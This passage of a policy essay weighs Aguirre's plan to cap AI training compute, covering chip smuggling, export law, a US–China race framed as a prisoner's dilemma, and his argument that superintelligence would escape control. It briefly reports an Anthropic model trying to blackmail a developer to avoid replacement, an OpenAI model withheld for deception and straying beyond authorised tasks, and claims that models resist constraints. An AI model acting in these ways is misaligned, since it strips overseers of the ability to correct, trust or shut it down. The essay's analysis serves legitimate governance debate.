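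Developers might also spread training over many sites. Aguirre's approved connections rely on large models usually needing very fast links between chips during training, but this constraint is weakening. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and Epoch AI expects developers may use more clusters per run if they can't keep making runs longer. Metered licences would still work, because they count operations wherever the chips are.

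Someone with unmetered chips would have to stay below the threshold for extra checks, which Aguirre equates to about 1,000 H100s. A training run at the cap would take about 290 clusters of that size for 100 days, and coordinating that many in secret would be very hard. After three years of better algorithms, 19 such clusters could produce an equally capable model.

### Chips that the rules don't reach

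American law already bars the sale of NVIDIA's best chips to China, but smugglers get around it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of controlled NVIDIA chips reached China in three months of 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth went through Malaysia. According to Fortune, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that one of the company's latest systems weighs nearly two tons.

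The later reports are more convincing than Huang's denial, and the quantities are large enough to matter. Aguirre puts the price of a B200, NVIDIA's best chip in early 2025, at about $50,000, so $3 billion would buy 60,000. Each does over twice the work of an H100, so a buyer who managed to collect them all could do nearly half of a run at the cap in 100 days. Location checks would make this harder, but they wouldn't work on older chips that can't receive the update.

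China also makes its own AI chips. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, produces them for Huawei with older ASML machines, because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. These chips are far behind the leading ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

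This gap makes a cap easier to enforce in the short run, since American regulators can reach most of the computing power. But Huawei would have no reason to comply with American controls, so Aguirre's plan requires China to impose the same controls on its own manufacturers. Supply chain pressure might slow China down for some years, but it can't replace an agreement.

Open-weight models are another problem, because anyone can download and run them. The best are only a few months behind the best closed models, and using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A cap on future training would not take that model out of circulation, but it could still prevent the release of more powerful ones. Aguirre would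 not exempt open-weight models from safety rules.

### NVIDIA's objections and the law

NVIDIA has publicly opposed remote controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hidden way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. This is a serious objection to metered licences, because anyone who stole the governor's keys might be able to shut down data centres across the world. Requiring signatures from several governors would reduce the risk. Aguirre acknowledges that his scheme looks much like nationalising computation, but he prefers that to governments and AI companies merging to control the most powerful systems.

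A location check can't shut down a chip, so Reber's argument is weaker against it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

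The rules in question are in the Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, Senator Banks's office shared a report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act, along with two other bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (*Tech*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October. The Chip Security Act was not yet law in November, when negotiators were still working on it and expected to release a final text in December.

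The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose location signals but could settle for inspections or company certifications. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler would have time to move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound.

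The bill's larger limitation for Aguirre's purposes is that it applies only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, while most AI computing power is in the United States. It would also check where chips are without limiting what they compute. The bill could get manufacturers used to building in security features, but metering every large cluster, including American ones, would require a different law.

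### How long a cap could last

Aguirre's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a cap would delay a given capability. If the computation needed for that capability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could match a model trained at the cap he now proposes after a little over six years. The training run would take 100 days and about 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP, so it would fall below both of his reporting thresholds. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, since his rate comes from image recognition and a cap might change how quickly algorithms improve.

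Aguirre expects caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and perhaps less relevant, but he thinks they would give people "valuable time" to learn how to control AI and decide what to allow. Regulators could extend that time by lowering the reporting thresholds, but they would then have to watch more clusters, including smaller ones. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity is also growing about 3.3-fold a year. Eventually regulators would be supervising universities and ordinary businesses, which would require much of the surveillance that Aguirre designed the scheme to avoid.

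## Would rival companies and governments agree to stop?

Aguirre's chip controls would hold only if the United States and China both imposed them, and each has an obvious reason to refuse. If AGI would give whoever builds it a lasting military and economic lead, each country does better by building it, whatever the other does. The table below scores the outcomes for the United States, with higher numbers better. China's scores are the same with the roles swapped. The numbers are illustrative, and Aguirre gives none.

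| United States | China | Value to the US if builders can control AGI | Value to the US if nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Stops | 4 | 0 |
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 3 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 0 |
| Stops | Builds | 1 | 0 |

If builders can control AGI, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the United States gets 4 instead of 3 by building if China stops, and 2 instead of 1 if China builds. China reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rival companies face a similar problem, but a government can solve it by requiring them all to stop at once, which nobody can do to two great powers.

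Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to the country that builds it. If he is right, neither rival country would gain by building AGI, and stopping would be in each one's own interest.

No government can be sure which column is right. Let *p* be the chance that builders can control AGI. If China stops, building is worth 4*p* to the United States and stopping is worth 3, so the United States should stop if *p* is below 3/4. If China builds, building is worth 2*p* and stopping only *p*, so the United States should build too unless *p* is zero. A government that put *p* below 3/4 would stop if it trusted its rival to stop, and build if it didn't. This is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because inspectors can give each government much of the assurance it needs that its rival has stopped.

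Aguirre thinks no country can win the race to AGI, because the winner would have to keep its rivals from building AGI too, and he doubts it could do so without a war. Rivals with nuclear weapons would see the danger coming and try to steal or sabotage the project first. This argument applies even if AGI can be controlled. But states don't always attack in such cases. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

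### Why AGI might absorb power

Aguirre gives his reasons in *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025. To have meaningful control of an AI system, people must be able to understand what it does, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that they couldn't do this with superintelligence, partly because they would be struggling against something faster and better at strategy than they are.

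Aguirre argues that even a well-meaning superintelligence would be too fast for companies and governments to control. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff get through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. They can't keep waiting for her, so they find ways to work around her. Competition makes this worse, since a company or army that stops to consult people will lose to one that doesn't.

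In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre adds a principle from control theory, Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs as many knobs as the system it controls has ways to vary. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The law is less decisive than this comparison suggests, because a controller has to match only the variation that matters to it, and someone who only wants to be able to turn the system off needs very few knobs. But an off switch works only if the system can't interfere with it. In a July 2025 interview on Spencer Greenberg's podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Aguirre cited a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail a developer to avoid being replaced.

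Aguirre does not claim a proof. He says the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and *Control Inversion* allows that people might control a superintelligence built from formally verified parts and expanded very gradually. In the table's terms, he thinks *p* is very low on the present course but not zero.

His case is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. He grants that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, but expects it to improve itself soon afterwards. A government that thought it could stop in time would still want AGI. *Control Inversion* describes a gradual change in which AI gives people less power and absorbs more of it. Better AI makes its owner stronger up to some point that nobody can locate in advance, so each country has a reason to go slightly further than its rival.

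Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the slow-executive analogy "quite persuasive" and wrote in *Import AI 435* that arguments like Aguirre's were getting harder to rebut (Clark, 2025). Anthropic has kept building more capable models. People can evidently accept much of the argument and keep racing, as the table predicts for anyone who doubts that the others will stop.

### If only one side is convinced

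Greenberg asked how much safer anyone would be if the US held back and China didn't. Aguirre answered that the American and Chinese governments must each decide, for their own reasons, that they don't want AI they can't control, and that it would be "a problem" if only one did. He thought neither had done so by mid-2025, and he called making the case his "job one".

Aguirre's argument could be dangerous if it persuaded only one government. Suppose the United States concluded that nobody could control AGI while China still expected to win the race to build it. American restraint wouldn't protect Americans from a Chinese superintelligence, so the United States would have a motive to stop the Chinese project by force. The argument is likely to lead to peace only if both governments accept it at about the same time.

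Aguirre's precedent is the late Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders came to see that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker through nuclear winter, and agreed to reduce their arsenals. He hopes governments will likewise recognise the race to build AGI as a "suicide race". However, fear of nuclear winter was only one reason for those agreements. The Soviet Union's economic troubles were another. Both countries had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and no comparable AGI disaster has happened to convince governments of the danger.

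The agreement would also be harder to maintain if powerful AI proved controllable. Aguirre told Greenberg that an AI strong enough to overpower the rest of the world would probably be beyond anyone's control, but he wouldn't rule out an exception. A country that found a way to control such an AI would have a strong reason to leave the agreement, and only inspections and penalties would keep it from doing so.

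### From a pause to a treaty

Aguirre's essay gives an example of how governments could get to an agreement in stages:

1. The American government, citing national security, asks companies to halt any training run above the cap. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, it requires developers to register large training runs and chipmakers to build in controls.
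3. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate a treaty. They create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members get technical help, while countries that stay out lose access to the best chips.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, which agrees limits with the members. The members then make those limits law.

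The threat to lift the pause fits badly with the rest of Aguirre's argument. If American leaders were sure that AGI would escape its builder's control, resuming work would endanger their own country, and China's leaders might not believe they would do it. The threat is credible only while American leaders remain unsure. Restricting chip exports is a better way to put pressure on China because it does far less harm to the United States.

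Since a treaty could take years, Aguirre wants strict liability to come first. Legislators could clarify who pays for harm without waiting for detailed technical standards. His scheme would treat building AGI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as the law already treats handling explosives. Victims could claim full damages from any company involved, and the companies would then divide the bill among themselves. Judges could order a halt before any harm occurred. A developer could avoid strict liability by using less than a tenth of the computation allowed under the caps.

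Liability would ease the race between American companies, because all of them would face the same risk. It would have little effect on a Chinese state project, and damages would not remedy a disaster that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent harm on that scale, and wants regulation to do so instead.

Other proposals go further than Aguirre's. *A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and put all frontier development under one international body. Aguirre endorses it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted a treaty with a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's. The treaty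 would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100 chips and restrict research into more efficient training. It would close the gaps that better algorithms and uncounted experiments leave in Aguirre's plan, but inspectors would have to watch far more people.

A milder plan would slow the development of superintelligence instead of banning it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report by Larsen and co-authors that recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies building superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The two governments may find this easier to accept than a ban, since neither would have to give up superintelligence. But if Aguirre is right that developers don't know how to control such a system, neither government would be able to control it unless researchers used the extra years to work out how.

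Greenberg also asked why society couldn't decide not to build AGI. Aguirre called this a "silver bullet" and wondered why people don't discuss it more. He blamed the desire for power, a sincere faith in technology, and the belief that AGI is inevitable. He found it "preposterous" that someone might defy a ban by running tens of thousands of advanced chips in a basement on a gigawatt of power. He is right about that, but a state could use a military site with its own power station. He also cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which worked because Washington and Moscow both backed it. But that treaty let them keep their own weapons, and an AI treaty would have to restrain the two strongest countries themselves.

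### How much political will exists

The website for *Keep the Future Human* calls Aguirre's measures "all politically feasible". The best evidence that people want a stop is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies did. Aguirre would go further than the statement, which doesn't mention AGI.

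The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with it. In the poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who would wait with people who would never allow it, and the sponsor was campaigning for the prohibition. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous product should wait until it is safe. AP-NORC, which has no such campaign, reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. That view supports slowing down, but someone can hold it without wanting a ban.

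Company leaders have become more open to slowing AI development. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said they wanted to slow the pace. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Google also backed a coordinated slowdown. According to Import AI, about 1,337 employees of Western AI labs asked the American government to help pace AI progress.

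These leaders say they want to slow down together, which is what companies would say if they feared the race but didn't trust one another. But such statements are weak evidence of what they would do. Aguirre observed in 2025 that companies say they favour reasonable regulation and then oppose nearly every bill. A better test would be whether they support a law that binds them.

In September, OpenAI chose on its own to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to the model's deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was willing to withhold a model it considered unsafe, at some commercial cost, but it kept working on the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November.

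### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. In 2024 he said that AI was "going to happen" and that the United States therefore had to lead China (Smith, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, 2025). After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax. He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

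A large lead can be a reason to pause, because a country far ahead can slow down for a while and still be ahead, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. To the objection that rivals would not stop, Aguirre replies that the United States and China are only racing to decide which of them loses control to superintelligence first. He would have the United States spend heavily on secure, controllable AI instead, much as it did on the Apollo programme. He argues that an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI would hardly speed up the work, because companies already spend so much on it, but would probably inspire a Chinese one.

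Trump's government has still agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, due to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But *Trump odbacuje kočnicu i suradnju o AI-ju* (Advance.hr, 2026) reports that officials in Washington had hoped for a deal on managing risks jointly, and that the presidents discussed the subject only briefly. At home, Trump announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six technology companies, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). His administration will accept voluntary safety measures and a way to communicate in a crisis, which is far less than the pause that would begin Aguirre's plan.

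Chinese officials sound more worried. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards.

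The essay suggests that some people in Beijing are willing to consider Aguirre's premise, but it doesn't commit China to stopping. Because China is behind, it would lose less from a slowdown than the United States would, and American officials have reason to wonder whether China would still be concerned if it took the lead.

According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND recommends that Washington spend money now to keep every option open, because nobody knows which strategy is best. By that reasoning, the government should develop ways to verify a pause even if it never uses them. Aguirre could welcome this as a first step, but keeping every option open also means staying ready to race to build AGI.

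### Power and resilience

Some critics fear a ban on superintelligence more than the race to build it. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, dismissed the 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. It leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and decide when to lift it, and that body might become the only one allowed to build superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz answered the statement's critics in *AI #140* (2025), arguing that if the worry is about setting off social changes nobody can control, building superintelligence would risk exactly that.

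Aguirre's chip controls would give governments a lot of power over computing, although he would let them see only how much computation people use, not their data or models. He also argues that AGI would concentrate power far more, in the companies or governments that own it or in the AI itself. That answers people who would rather build AGI, but it doesn't make a powerful regulator safe. The hardest case is a government that enforces the cap on everyone else and secretly exempts its own military. Only foreign inspectors could catch it, so the agency would need access to sites that great powers rarely open to outsiders.

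Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan criticise the wider debate about superintelligence, not Aguirre in particular. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast its effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

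If they are right, being first is worth less than the racers think, because a country would need years to put its AGI to full use. That weakens the case for racing, but also the case for a ban. Aguirre supports some of the same defences, such as using AI to rewrite vulnerable software, and he agrees that society might adapt to many of AI's effects if it had "*much* more time". But he doesn't think it will have that time without a cap, or that better institutions could contain a superintelligence once someone had built it.
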